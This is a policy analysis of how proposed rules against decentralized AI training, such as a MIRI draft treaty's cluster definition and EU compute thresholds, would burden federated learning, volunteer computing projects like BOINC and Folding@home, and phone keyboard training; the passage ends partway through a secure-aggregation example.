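# How Rules Against Decentralized AI Training Would Affect Federated Learning, Volunteer Computing, Universities and Open-Source Projects

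## The countermeasures and the projects they could catch

Decentralized AI training is the training of one model on computers that belong to many independent parties and exchange their results over ordinary internet links. This was long impractical for large language models, because the chips had to exchange results after every small step over very fast cables. Developers therefore packed thousands of specialized chips into one building. Regulators came to rely on this concentration, because such a building draws a great deal of electricity, appears on satellite images and has an owner whom an inspector can question. Newer methods cut the communication several hundredfold, and researchers who favor limits on AI have proposed countermeasures in response: rules or technical controls that would detect or prevent large training runs on scattered hardware.

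Other projects also compute on scattered hardware. Phone makers improve their keyboards through federated learning, in which the data stays on the phones and only model updates are sent. Hospitals can use the same technique on patient records. Volunteers lend idle processors to Folding@home, which simulates how proteins fold, and to projects on BOINC, a software platform for donated computing. Universities run modest clusters, and some open-source groups train models on machines that strangers contribute. The countermeasures aren't aimed at any of these projects but could still catch them, depending on what their computers do and what the rule covers. Most rules define what they cover by the size of a training run.

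### The size of a training run

A neural network is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run sets these numbers. To train a language model, software splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words). In the forward pass, the network predicts each token from the ones before it. The backward pass then calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and a procedure called the optimizer adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error.

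The usual measure of all this work is FLOP, short for floating-point operations: additions and multiplications of decimal numbers. FLOP/s, with the stroke, is a speed. Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), gave the estimate that regulators now use. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations. The backward pass costs roughly twice as much, another 4N. Over D tokens the total is

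C ≈ 6ND

In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) adopts this formula for many language models. It gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens: 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Developers may also estimate compute from their hardware use, multiplying the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the peak speed of a chip and the share of that speed they achieve. The Commission accepts an error of 30 percent with either method.

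Neither formula considers where the computation takes place. The Commission tells developers to count any computation that directly contributes to parameter updates. To judge whether a model crosses the highest EU threshold, they must also include the computation behind any weights they have merged or averaged. Forty machines in forty towns therefore add up to the same total as forty in one rack. The total is harder to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering survey, found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on figures that developers reported themselves.

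### Federated averaging and DiLoCo

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning with phones in mind, since people type passwords and private messages on them that nobody should copy to a data center. Their algorithm, federated averaging, runs in rounds. One round with k participants goes as follows:

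1. The server sends the current weights, θ, to every participant.
2. Each participant trains its own copy for H steps on its own data, without contact with the others, and arrives at slightly different weights, θᵢ.
3. Each participant sends back the result or, equivalently, the change θ − θᵢ.
4. The server averages the changes, subtracts the average from θ and begins the next round with the new weights.

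In the original version, the server picks a random fraction of the phones each round and counts those with more data more heavily in the average. The common starting point in step 1 is essential. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks, the result was poor if the networks had started from different random weights, but if they had started from the same weights, the average did better on the full training set than either network alone.

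The original description has the server average the weights themselves. Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Federated Optimization*, pointed out that averaging the changes comes to the same thing:

(1/k) Σ θᵢ = θ − (1/k) Σ (θ − θᵢ)

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and two hospitals move it to 0.80 and 0.90. The mean decrease is 0.15, so the new weight is 0.85, which is also the average of the two results. The right-hand form is more useful because the server can treat the mean change as a direction of improvement and feed it to any optimizer. Reddi and colleagues called this wider family of methods FedOpt.

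DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), the best-known method for training language models over slow links, belongs to that family. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) kept the four steps but changed the optimizers. Participants use AdamW, the standard choice for language models, and the server uses Nesterov momentum, which carries part of the movement from earlier rounds into the current one. They note that if the server used plain gradient descent instead, its update would be equivalent to classical federated averaging. *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* (2026), a later paper on refining the method, still describes DiLoCo as "the canonical FedOpt instantiation for LLM pretraining".

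In the main experiment, eight workers continued training a 150-million-parameter model on web text and exchanged their changes to the model once every 500 steps, for 128 rounds. The resulting perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 of a conventional run with the same amount of computation and 500 times the communication. The final result differed little when the workers held different kinds of text, much as hospitals hold data on different patients. By the 6ND formula, the whole experiment used about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a fortieth of the lowest threshold in the strictest current proposal.

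Because the methods are so similar, a regulator cannot tell a hospital project from a hidden language-model run by the algorithm alone. On a participant's machine or its network connection, both look like local training followed by an exchange of model updates. The outer optimizer matters for quality, since plain averaging performed poorly in the DiLoCo tests, but it doesn't help a regulator tell the projects apart. It runs on the server after the updates arrive, and federated-learning researchers also use momentum there.

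Federated learning among hospitals resembles the training these rules target more closely than federated learning on phones does. Reddi and colleagues separate "cross-device" learning, in which a small fraction of many phones joins each round, from "cross-silo" learning among large institutions, most of which join every round and keep their working state between rounds, much as DiLoCo's workers do. Model size, the type of data, total FLOP and who runs the project would all help distinguish a hospital project from the targeted training, but an inspector can learn these only by investigating further or taking someone's word. Some federated systems deliberately limit what can be seen by using secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that prevents even the server from learning more than the sum of the participants' updates.

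### Who owns the machines, and what they compute

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes separating distributed training, which uses several distant sites under one organization, from decentralized training, which uses hardware that a community contributes. Policy debate often blurs the two. OpenAI used distributed training for GPT-4.5. The paper's example of decentralized training is INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters that the startup Prime Intellect trained on graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation) on different continents. Both approaches use the same algorithms, but a company with five data centers has a single legal address, while the contributors to a community project have hundreds between them.

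Kryś and colleagues define decentralized training as training without a central coordinator, but they add that no training protocol had fully eliminated the coordinator. The number of independent contributors is the more workable test. Under that test, training by a federation of hospitals is also decentralized, and a statute that used the word without qualification would cover it.

Volunteer computing involves a different kind of work. A project server divides a large problem into independent jobs, sends each volunteer's computer a job and collects the answer. The computers do not exchange a shared model, and usually they are not training anything. Volunteer projects resemble decentralized training in their scale and in who owns the hardware. At its peak Folding@home used about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million ordinary processors, and it was the first pool of computers to pass 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Kryś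 and colleagues cite it as a precedent for pooling hardware on a global scale, but they warn that AI workloads are very different and that the raw figure should not be applied to them. A rule based only on chip counts and speed would ignore that difference.

### Three families of countermeasure

The proposals fall into three families: workload monitoring, consumer-hardware controls and network liability. The strictest text to combine several of them is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a November 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It aims to halt work toward AI that surpasses humans at every cognitive task. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between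 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would require advance reporting and written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, although the draft's own notes describe reporting without approval. Smaller runs would need neither. Any set or network of AI chips with more combined computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-center chips would have to be housed in a declared and monitored facility. A technical body could grant exceptions, for instance for medical technology. The draft is not law. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues offer it as an illustration, call its numbers guesses and see no political will for it yet.

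**Workload monitoring** means finding out what chips are computing, through declarations, power and network measurements, or software on the machine. Some laws already require declarations. Under the EU's AI Act, developers must notify the Commission of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and since August 2, 2026 the Commission can enforce such duties with fines. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) summarizes California's SB 53 as setting transparency and incident-reporting duties above 10²⁶ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order required reports on large training runs and large clusters until the government revoked it in January 2025.

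Measuring workloads independently to enforce these thresholds is still only a proposal, and the tools vary in readiness. Ansari rates cloud billing records as usable now. Software that classifies workloads has recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but in cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested it on disguised workloads, and its accuracy falls when training is spread over several providers. Power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate modeling or from molecular dynamics, the kind of work Folding@home does. No published study reports how often such monitoring misclassifies these workloads as AI training, so the number of innocent projects it would flag is unknown. Counters built into the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to become widespread.

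**Consumer-hardware controls** would restrict what private buyers can obtain or what their machines can do. Their use against decentralized training is also only a proposal. In the MIRI draft, governments would make "reasonable efforts to monitor the sale and aggregation of AI chips" below the cluster size. The US Congress is closer to acting on a related idea, tracking where chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill against smuggling to China, would rely on facility inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In November it was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defense act. On December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a slate of chip bills for the same package, according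 to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March covers chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country, according to the passage that Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. That wording doesn't cover a card that a student buys in Ohio. However, a manufacturer might find it simpler to build the mechanism into every chip in a product line, including those sold to domestic buyers.

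**Network liability** means holding those who run, host, maintain or contribute to a computing network legally responsible for what the network computes. It is the least developed of the three countermeasures. EU law currently assigns duties to the "provider" instead. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines a provider as the entity that develops a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A volunteer who only lends a graphics card does not fit that definition, but the group that publishes a crowd-trained model might.

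The American rule closest to network liability concerns hosts. Since November 19, 2026 the US has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it is meant to close a route around export controls through data centers in third countries. The license requirement depends on who the customer is, while network liability would also make the host responsible for the customer's calculation.

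The FLOP thresholds in these texts lie far apart:

| Training compute | Consequence above the line | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Advance report and inspectors' approval | Proposal (MIRI draft) |
| 10²³ FLOP | Indicative sign of a general-purpose model, with documentation and copyright duties | EU guidance on duties in force |
| 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Ban | Proposal (MIRI draft) |
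| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | Proposal (MIRI draft) |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk: notification, evaluation, incident reports | In force (EU) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency and incident reports | In force (California) |

The Commission's sample model, at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, is just under the first EU threshold and well inside the range where the MIRI draft calls for inspectors. That range starts at 10²² FLOP, which a small laboratory could reach. An H100 performs 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so 16 of them, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a little over a week at full speed, or about two weeks at the 50 percent utilization the Commission assumes in its examples.

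### Rahman's ratings of the burden on bystanders

Rahman, who also works at MIRI and uses its draft as his test case, rated six countermeasures both for their effect on evaders and for their burden on people who are not conducting such training. His simulations, which extrapolate from much smaller experiments, lead him to conclude that a determined and well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold on hardware that escapes the proposed registration rules. His burden ratings run from very low to extreme:

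| Countermeasure | Burden on bystanders | Reason given for the burden rating | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet bandwidth | Extreme | Consumer connections would fall far below present speeds | No |
| Internet traffic monitoring | Medium | None | No |
| Chip registry with location verification | Low | None | Yes |
| Memory threshold for registering clusters | Low | Workstations, single servers and rendering farms stay below it | Yes |
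| Challenge inspections (visits at short notice) | Low | None | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | Very low | They need no new hardware or chip design | Yes |

Rahman's ratings, which he labels "qualitative", are his own judgments and are not based on any measurement of cost. For half of the measures, he gives no reason for the burden he assigns. He does not discuss federated learning or volunteer computing.

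The "extreme" rating for bandwidth caps looks right for federated learning in particular. McMahan and colleagues named communication as its main constraint and assumed that phones could upload at most about a megabyte per second. The "medium" rating for traffic monitoring is harder to assess. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so a monitor can see only its volume and routing, and a federated project can resemble a DiLoCo run in both. Because the two share an algorithm, it is reasonable to expect false alarms, but nobody has counted them.

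The "low" ratings depend on details that legislators would still have to settle. A chip registry would place little burden on the public if it covered only data-center hardware, but much more if it also covered graphics cards in homes. A short-notice inspection would be more intrusive in a hospital that keeps patient records on the machines being inspected than in a commercial data center.

Rahman makes the fullest case for the memory threshold, but his figures do not quite match. Clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, would have to register, yet he describes the burden as falling only on clusters with 4,000 gigabytes or more. A university department with three 640-gigabyte servers has 1,920 gigabytes, so it would have to register, but he does not count it among those burdened.

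## Folding@home and BOINC under a cluster-registration rule

Any rule that requires large clusters to register has to define which chips form one cluster. This is easy for three servers in one room but harder for Folding@home and BOINC, which use volunteers' computers in thousands of separate homes for the same research. Under part of the MIRI draft agreement's definition, a whole volunteer network could count as a single cluster that has to move into a monitored building.

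### Jobs, checks and credit

Any research group can run its own project on BOINC. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019) describes the system, which Anderson's team at the University of California, Berkeley, began building in 2002. A volunteer installs a program called the client and chooses one or more projects. The client contacts a project's server, reports the computer's hardware and downloads a job, which is a scientific program and its input files. The client normally runs the job at the lowest priority, so that the owner hardly notices, then uploads the output and requests more jobs. Projects aim for jobs that take about an hour.

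The server has to check the results it receives, because volunteers are anonymous and some computers return wrong or falsified results. BOINC's standard method is to send the same job to two unrelated computers. If the outputs agree, the server accepts them; if not, it sends the job to a third. Double-checking everything would halve the useful capacity, so the server checks a computer less often once it has returned a long run of correct results. In many physical simulations, tiny rounding differences between processor types can grow into different but equally valid results, so the server compares only computers of the same type. Volunteers receive credit for each validated job, based on its estimated number of operations, and compete for credit individually and in teams.

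Folding@home runs its own software and studies how proteins move. A protein can take milliseconds to fold, far longer than one home computer could simulate. The project therefore runs many short simulations in parallel, sorts the shapes they reach into a statistical map and starts new simulations from those shapes. Many of these pieces of simulation, called work units, continue from the results of earlier ones, so the server sets a deadline and sends a late unit to another volunteer. In 2010 the project used this method to simulate 1.52 milliseconds of a slow-folding protein's motion, a thousand times longer than earlier simulations. Folding@home has contributed to 226 scientific papers, and Rosetta@home, a BOINC project that predicts protein structures, has contributed to 234.

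### Current size and use

Both networks are far below their peaks. In 2018, according to Anderson, about 700,000 devices with 560,000 GPUs took part in volunteer computing, at an average of 93 petaFLOP/s (one petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s). In August 2026, BOINC had 130,853 active computers, 25,314 volunteers and an average speed of 15.2 petaFLOP/s. The code of BOINC's website estimates that speed by dividing one day's credit by 200 million. Folding@home ran at 12.9 petaFLOP/s in October 2025.

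Folding@home set its speed record in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when new volunteers increased its speed tenfold. In the forum thread *F@H OS Stats*, users copied two speeds, 474 and 958 petaFLOP/s, from the project's statistics page. The lower, "native" figure counts the operations the hardware performs, while the higher one counts the operations an ordinary PC processor would need for the same work. For example, a graphics chip may calculate a square root in one operation, where a PC processor needs several. A few days after users posted these figures, Folding@home first passed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by the higher count.

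Kryś and colleagues calculate that GPUs supplied about 94 percent of the speed at that peak. BOINC projects are more mixed in the hardware they use, which matters for a rule about AI chips. Einstein@Home, which searches for pulsars, uses GPUs, while Rosetta@home, climateprediction.net and CERN's LHC@home use only ordinary processors.

Hardly any of this computing trains AI. World Community Grid's *By project* lists four active research projects, on arthritis, COVID-19, African rainfall and cancer. Other BOINC projects look for prime numbers or simulate the Milky Way. MLC@Home, a BOINC project that studied how to interpret machine-learning models, closed in October 2022. The clearest exception, Leela Chess Zero, is outside BOINC. It uses practice games played on volunteers' machines to train neural networks to play chess. None of the projects on the current lists has training a language model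 as its stated purpose.

### The cluster definition, clause by clause

The MIRI draft calls any set of AI chips above its size limit a covered chip cluster. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents comes to 15,840 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP/s) at 16-bit precision. Chips belong to the same networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- they "are physically co-located";
- the bandwidth between separate machines adds up to more than 25 gigabits per second;
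- they "are networked to perform workloads together".

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* uses the same wording. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for a halt to superintelligence research.

Gaming cards count as AI chips in both texts. The definition names GPUs and adds hardware that owners can effectively repurpose for AI. In their notes, Scher and colleagues explain that no bright line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so they rely on total capacity and would monitor any large enough set of chips that could train or run AI. It is unclear whether ordinary processors count, so Rosetta@home and LHC@home have a stronger case for falling outside the definition than Folding@home does.

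The **co-location** condition exempts nearly all volunteers. The first computer in the *Top computers* ranking of NumberFields@home, a BOINC mathematics project, has two Nvidia RTX 4080 gaming cards. Recent high-end gaming cards are rated at very roughly 100 to 400 TFLOP/s at 16-bit precision, depending on the model and on how the manufacturer counts, so an owner would need somewhere between 40 and 160 of them in one building to reach the threshold. Few individuals have that many, though a large internet café might.

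Scher and colleagues intend the bandwidth condition to protect the public, noting that 25 gigabits per second is faster than internet connections outside data centers. A single home connection falls below that limit, but the definition adds up the bandwidth between all the machines, so a thousand homes with 25 megabits per second each would reach it together. BOINC's 130,853 computers would reach it with less than 0.2 megabits per second each. A project could reply that its volunteers' machines connect only to a server, not to each other. The draft doesn't settle whether the sum covers links that machines use or links that they could use. If the aim is to spare home connections, the limit should apply to each connection separately.

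**Networked workloads** is the condition that plainly covers volunteer computing. Folding@home's computers are on a network, and together they simulate one protein. The sentence does not require a fast link, a common owner or any AI training. Scher and colleagues do not mention volunteer computing, and they say they want to spare hobbyists, which suggests that they did not intend the wording to cover it.

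### Measured speed and rated speed

Whether a network exceeds 15,840 TFLOP/s depends on how the regulator measures it. These are the speeds that the projects achieve on real work:

| Network | Date | Measured speed (TFLOP/s) | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home, native count | March 2020 | 473,938 | 30 times |
| Folding@home, native count | October 2025 | 12,900 | 81% |
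| All BOINC projects | August 2026 | 15,220 | 96% |
| Einstein@Home | March 2023 | 4,099 | 26% |
| GPUGRID | March 2023 | 422 | 2.7% |
| World Community Grid | March 2023 | 293 | 1.9% |
| LHC@home | March 2023 | 40 | 0.3% |

Folding@home's 2020 peak, rounded to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, was about 63 times the threshold. The comparison is rough because the projects mostly calculate with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, while the threshold assumes 16-bit numbers, which graphics cards usually process faster. By measured speed, every current BOINC project in the table would be exempt, and Folding@home would now be slightly below the threshold.

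The draft does not use measured speed, however. It adds up a rating for each chip called Total Processing Performance, or TPP, which US export controls also use:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (bits per number)

An H100 performs 495 trillion multiply-and-add operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. Sixteen of them have a TPP of 253,440. By coincidence, 15,840 is also the combined speed of sixteen H100s in TFLOP/s. TPP is based on a chip's maximum speed, so it stays the same even if the owner plays games all evening and lets a research project use the card only at night.

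This changes the result for small projects. GPUGRID, which simulates proteins on Nvidia cards, achieved under 3 percent of the threshold in March 2023. GPUGRID's *View breakdown by BOINC version* (2026) lists 1,754 active computers. If each contributes one card, the project becomes a covered cluster at an average rating of just over 9 TFLOP/s per card, and modern gaming cards are rated at many times that. A project with a few hundred recent cards would qualify, even if its scientific output seemed negligible compared with a data center's.

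Membership also changes faster than a register could be updated. Between March 20 and April 12, 2020, Folding@home grew from 0.96 to 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by the higher count. Scher and colleagues say the cluster-size threshold may also have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents, and the draft lets the head of its technical body make an immediate thirty-day change to it if delay would pose a security risk.

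### What registration would require of a home

Governments would have 120 days to find every covered cluster and consolidate it in declared facilities. Inspectors would have continuous access to these sites, possibly with cameras, power measurements and controls on the chips. The draft suggests that an inspection team should be able to reach each cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. Governments would not be allowed to leave chips in so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible, a requirement that a network of private homes inherently fails.

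The paperwork would be just as unworkable. Governments would have to update a register every 90 days with the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. To choose suitable jobs, a BOINC server records what kind of processor and graphics card volunteers have, but not their street address. Anderson lists anonymity and the constant turnover of computers among the basic features of volunteer computing. Moving a chip would require 14 days' notice and approval, even for a student taking a gaming PC home for the summer.

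For small groups of chips, Scher and colleagues propose moving the hardware into a larger data center and letting the owner use it remotely. They consider this "not an overly onerous restriction", since cloud customers already work this way. That is a fair point for a company with twenty servers, but a volunteer's gaming card also runs the owner's display. A project that had to house its volunteers' cards would also lose the free hardware, electricity and internet access it depends on. Anderson put the cost of a typical project at about $100,000 a year in 2018 and estimated that equivalent cloud computing would cost 420 times as much.

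In practice, the project would probably switch off its GPU jobs or close, and its volunteers would keep their computers. The collateral burden would be lost research. Even shutting down this way could conflict with the draft, which forbids governments to break up a set of chips so that it no longer counts as a cluster. A sensible authority would not apply that ban to volunteers who leave Folding@home, but the text has no exception for them. The draft's power to exempt medical technology and other safe activities doesn't clearly help either, because it appears in the article on training runs, and the rule covers Folding@home's hardware even though the project trains nothing.

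### Why the clause is hard to remove

With bandwidth measured per connection, deleting the words about networked workloads would exempt Folding@home and BOINC from the rule. It would also exempt a group of strangers training a language model over home internet connections, because low-communication training was designed for links far slower than 25 gigabits per second.

Scher and colleagues write in their notes that the cluster limit must be low enough to make training across several small sets of chips difficult. They estimate that one set at the limit would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the point at which the draft bans training. That delay is a safeguard only if many such sets count as a covered cluster when they pool their work.

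The large training run would still be illegal after deletion, because the draft's training ban applies whatever the hardware. The If Anyone Builds It text also restricts research into decentralized training methods. But the regulator would lose the early warning, since the chips would not be registered or inspected. Enforcing the ban would then depend on informants, chip sales records and intelligence work.

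Reading "together" more narrowly does not solve the problem. A test of how often machines are in contact would not reliably separate training from volunteer computing. The machines that trained INTELLECT-1 combined their results only once every 38 minutes, as Kryś and colleagues report, and the developers could have lengthened the interval. A BOINC computer with hour-long jobs contacts its server about as often. A test of whether each machine's next task depends on what the others have produced would separate training from most BOINC projects, whose jobs are independent. It would still leave Folding@home in doubt, because its new simulations start from the results of old ones.

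### Counting only high-bandwidth memory

A simpler line runs through the hardware. Data-center AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory, while current gaming cards use cheaper types. Scher and colleagues themselves mention large amounts of this memory as a way to recognize AI chips in the factory. If only chips with high-bandwidth memory counted toward a cluster, nearly all volunteers would be out of the rule at once, and nobody would need to examine what their computers were doing. (Rahman's proposed memory threshold uses the same marker, in gigabytes.)

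A few volunteers' computers would still count toward the threshold. The second-ranked computer in the NumberFields@home list, for example, has four Tesla V100s, older data-center cards with high-bandwidth memory. But the rule would cover a project only if its cards of this kind exceeded the threshold by themselves, which is much less likely than a project exceeding it under the present text.

The drawback is that training on gaming cards would not appear in the register. For now, the cards' limited memory restricts such training. A model with 10 billion parameters, the size of INTELLECT-1, needs 20 gigabytes for its weights alone at 16-bit precision, and training it takes several times that. An RTX 4080 has 16 gigabytes. A group using such cards would have to split each copy of the model between machines, and Kryś and colleagues say it is an open question whether low-communication methods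 can be extended to do this. The memory limit could also become less of an obstacle over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, and they warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if research continued. They did not use a memory test themselves because they consider memory less important than operations per second. A memory test is inexpensive and respects privacy, but a regulator would have to revise it as methods improve.

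### Listing approved projects

A regulator could list volunteer computing projects and exempt the computers that serve them. This seems practical because there are few projects. BOINC's official list had 26 entries in February 2026, and Folding@home would add one more. Science United already assigns volunteers to vetted projects based on the research fields they choose.

BOINC was designed so that no central body has to approve a project. Each project runs its own server, and volunteers can join by entering its web address in the client. Five new projects opened between September and early November 2026, including a simulation of space debris, a puzzle search and two that look for the keys to Bitcoin challenge addresses. Most are not backed by a university. An approval procedure that a CERN department could manage might stop a hobbyist with a mathematical problem. A regulator would also have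 to decide whether a Bitcoin puzzle deserves the same exemption as cancer research.

A regulator who approved a project by name would also know little about what it runs. Anderson describes a wrapper that lets BOINC run arbitrary existing programs, and "universal apps" in which the scientific software arrives as an input file inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer within the volunteer's computer. One approved app can then run many different programs. Projects must sign their apps cryptographically, which stops an intruder on the server from replacing them, but they do not sign input files. A regulator who approved the signed part of a universal app would therefore not have reviewed the scientific software. The list would have to cover the workload as well as the project, and someone would have to check it again whenever the research changed.

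### Counting only machines that exchange model updates

The remaining option is to limit the clause to distributed training, the activity that worries its drafters. Chips in different places would count together only if they sent each other, or a common server, updates to the parameters of a shared model. The clause would still cover DiLoCo and INTELLECT-1, but not protein simulations or searches for pulsars and prime numbers, however many computers they used.

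For Folding@home and BOINC, inspectors could check this without entering volunteers' homes. Every project has a server that creates the jobs and collects the results. An inspector could take a sample of jobs from it, including the input files, rerun them, and check whether the outputs match and what they contain. The draft already lists rerunning declared workloads as a verification method, and BOINC projects do much the same to catch faulty computers. As in BOINC's own checks, the inspector would sometimes need a matching type of processor. Inspections would cover a few dozen servers instead of 130,000 computers. They would still burden a project with one part-time administrator, and nobody has estimated the cost.

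The test would miss training in which remote machines generate data while a central computer adjusts the model, because the remote machines never send a model update. Leela Chess Zero's volunteers contribute chess games in this way, and developers can divide the work similarly when they improve a language model by letting it attempt problems and rewarding good attempts. Extending the definition to any computer whose output is used for training would close this gap, but it could also bring Folding@home back in, because the project shares its simulation data with other researchers, who may train models on it. A workable definition would probably have to depend on whether the machines run the model being trained, which would cover Leela Chess Zero's machines but not Folding@home's.

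Of the three changes, this one fits the rule's purpose most closely and burdens volunteers the least for the detection it preserves. It works for volunteer projects because they have an identifiable server that an inspector can examine. A peer-to-peer network, where participants coordinate among themselves, would have no such server. Federated learning would still fall under the definition, because phones and hospitals send back the kind of update the test counts.

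## Phone keyboards: federated learning under device and traffic monitoring

Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, is one of the oldest and best-documented uses of federated learning. It had over 1 billion installs in 2018, according to *Applied Federated Learning* (2018). Its models are tiny compared with those that AI rules target, but millions of phones help train them, so a regulator who counts devices or watches internet traffic could mistake keyboard training for a much larger training run.

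### Small models and millions of phones

Gboard's language models suggest the next word and help correct typing errors. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that these models have 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, depending on the vocabulary. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares two Google systems. In the older system, phones train the model and send back updates. In the newer one, phones send encrypted training data to protected hardware on Google's servers, which trains the model. The largest model Google has trained this way has 10 million parameters.

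Apple also built a federated system, which has contributed to Siri and the QuickType keyboard. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) describes a different Apple model, which picks the app that should handle a request to the phone's assistant. The paper doesn't give the model's size.

| Training run | Phones per round | Rounds | Contributions available |
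|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard, Japanese, older system | 6,500 | 3,000 | 8.5 million phones over 38 days |
| Gboard, Japanese, newer system | 6,500 | 3,000 | 17.8 million uploads in about 6 days |
| Gboard, English, older system | 6,500 | 8,616 | Not given; the run took 85 days |
| Gboard, English, newer system | 6,500 | 5,000 | 11.8 million uploads |
| Apple app selection, simulation | 1,000 to 10,000 | 500 | 788,000 records |

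Both companies add differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the finished model. The software caps the size of each phone's contribution and adds random noise, so that nobody can tell from the result whether a particular person took part. Apple states the limit as ε, with a small allowance δ for failure: one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. Google uses a related measure, zCDP, whose value is written ρ. Smaller values mean stronger privacy in both systems, and a standard formula converts one into the other:

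ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, Google's newer system produced an English model with ρ = 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model then in use. Typing speed and the rate at which people changed suggestions stayed about the same. With δ at one in a million, the two ρ values convert to an ε of about 3.7 and 6.6. Apple's simulations used an ε of 2 with the same δ, but assumed only one record per person.

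### Training compute and combined speed

The 6ND formula needs the number of tokens, and Google doesn't publish how much text a phone processes in each round. Suppose it is 1,000 tokens. The longest run in the table had 8,616 × 6,500, or 56 million, phone contributions. With 10 million parameters, the total is:

C ≈ 6 × 10⁷ × (5.6 × 10⁷ × 10³) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The MIRI draft would require reports from 10²² FLOP, about 3,000 times the estimate for this run. An error in the assumed amount of text would hardly matter, because each phone would have to process about 3 million tokens every time it took part to reach that threshold, and phones in this run could take part every six days. Google also pretrained its 2023 models on public web text, but even a trillion tokens of pretraining would add only 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the largest model.

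Apple's run is harder to estimate without a model size, but it must also be far below the threshold of 10²² FLOP. In the larger simulation, each of the 500 rounds used 10,000 phones, and each phone made three passes over one record. If every record counted as 1,000 tokens, the model would need 110 billion parameters to reach the threshold, far too many to train on a phone.

A limit on combined speed leads to a very different result. The MIRI draft's limit of 15,840 TFLOP/s, divided among 6,500 phones, is 2.4 TFLOP/s each. The graphics processors in recent high-end phones have peak speeds of roughly that at 16-bit precision, while cheaper phones are slower. If a regulator instead counted all 8.5 million phones that contributed to the Japanese model, the phones would reach the limit at only 1.9 billion operations per second each, which even an old smartphone can manage. The draft does not make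 clear whether phone processors count as AI chips.

These phones do very little computation by comparison. Assuming 1,000 tokens, the 85-day English run averaged less than half a TFLOP/s across all its phones. One H100 running at full speed could do the same arithmetic in about an hour. The phones take so long because they join only when they are charging, are on Wi-Fi and have enough battery. As with volunteer computing, a limit on rated speed does not account for this part-time participation.

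The newer system also changes which machines do the training. The phones no longer send model updates, and Google used as few as 14 server machines in its experiments. A rule that counts only machines exchanging updates would count the phones in the older system but not in the newer one.

### Secure aggregation with three phones

A model update contains traces of the data behind it, so updates sent one by one could reveal something about each phone's owner to the server. Secure aggregation gives the server only the sum of the updates. Suppose phones A, B and C each have one number to send, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, like a clock with 100 hours.

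1. Each phone turns its update into a whole number from 0 to 99. Here A has 5, B has 3 and C has 9.
2. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. The server passes their messages along but can't work out the mask. A and B agree on 62, A and C on 17, and B and C on 80.
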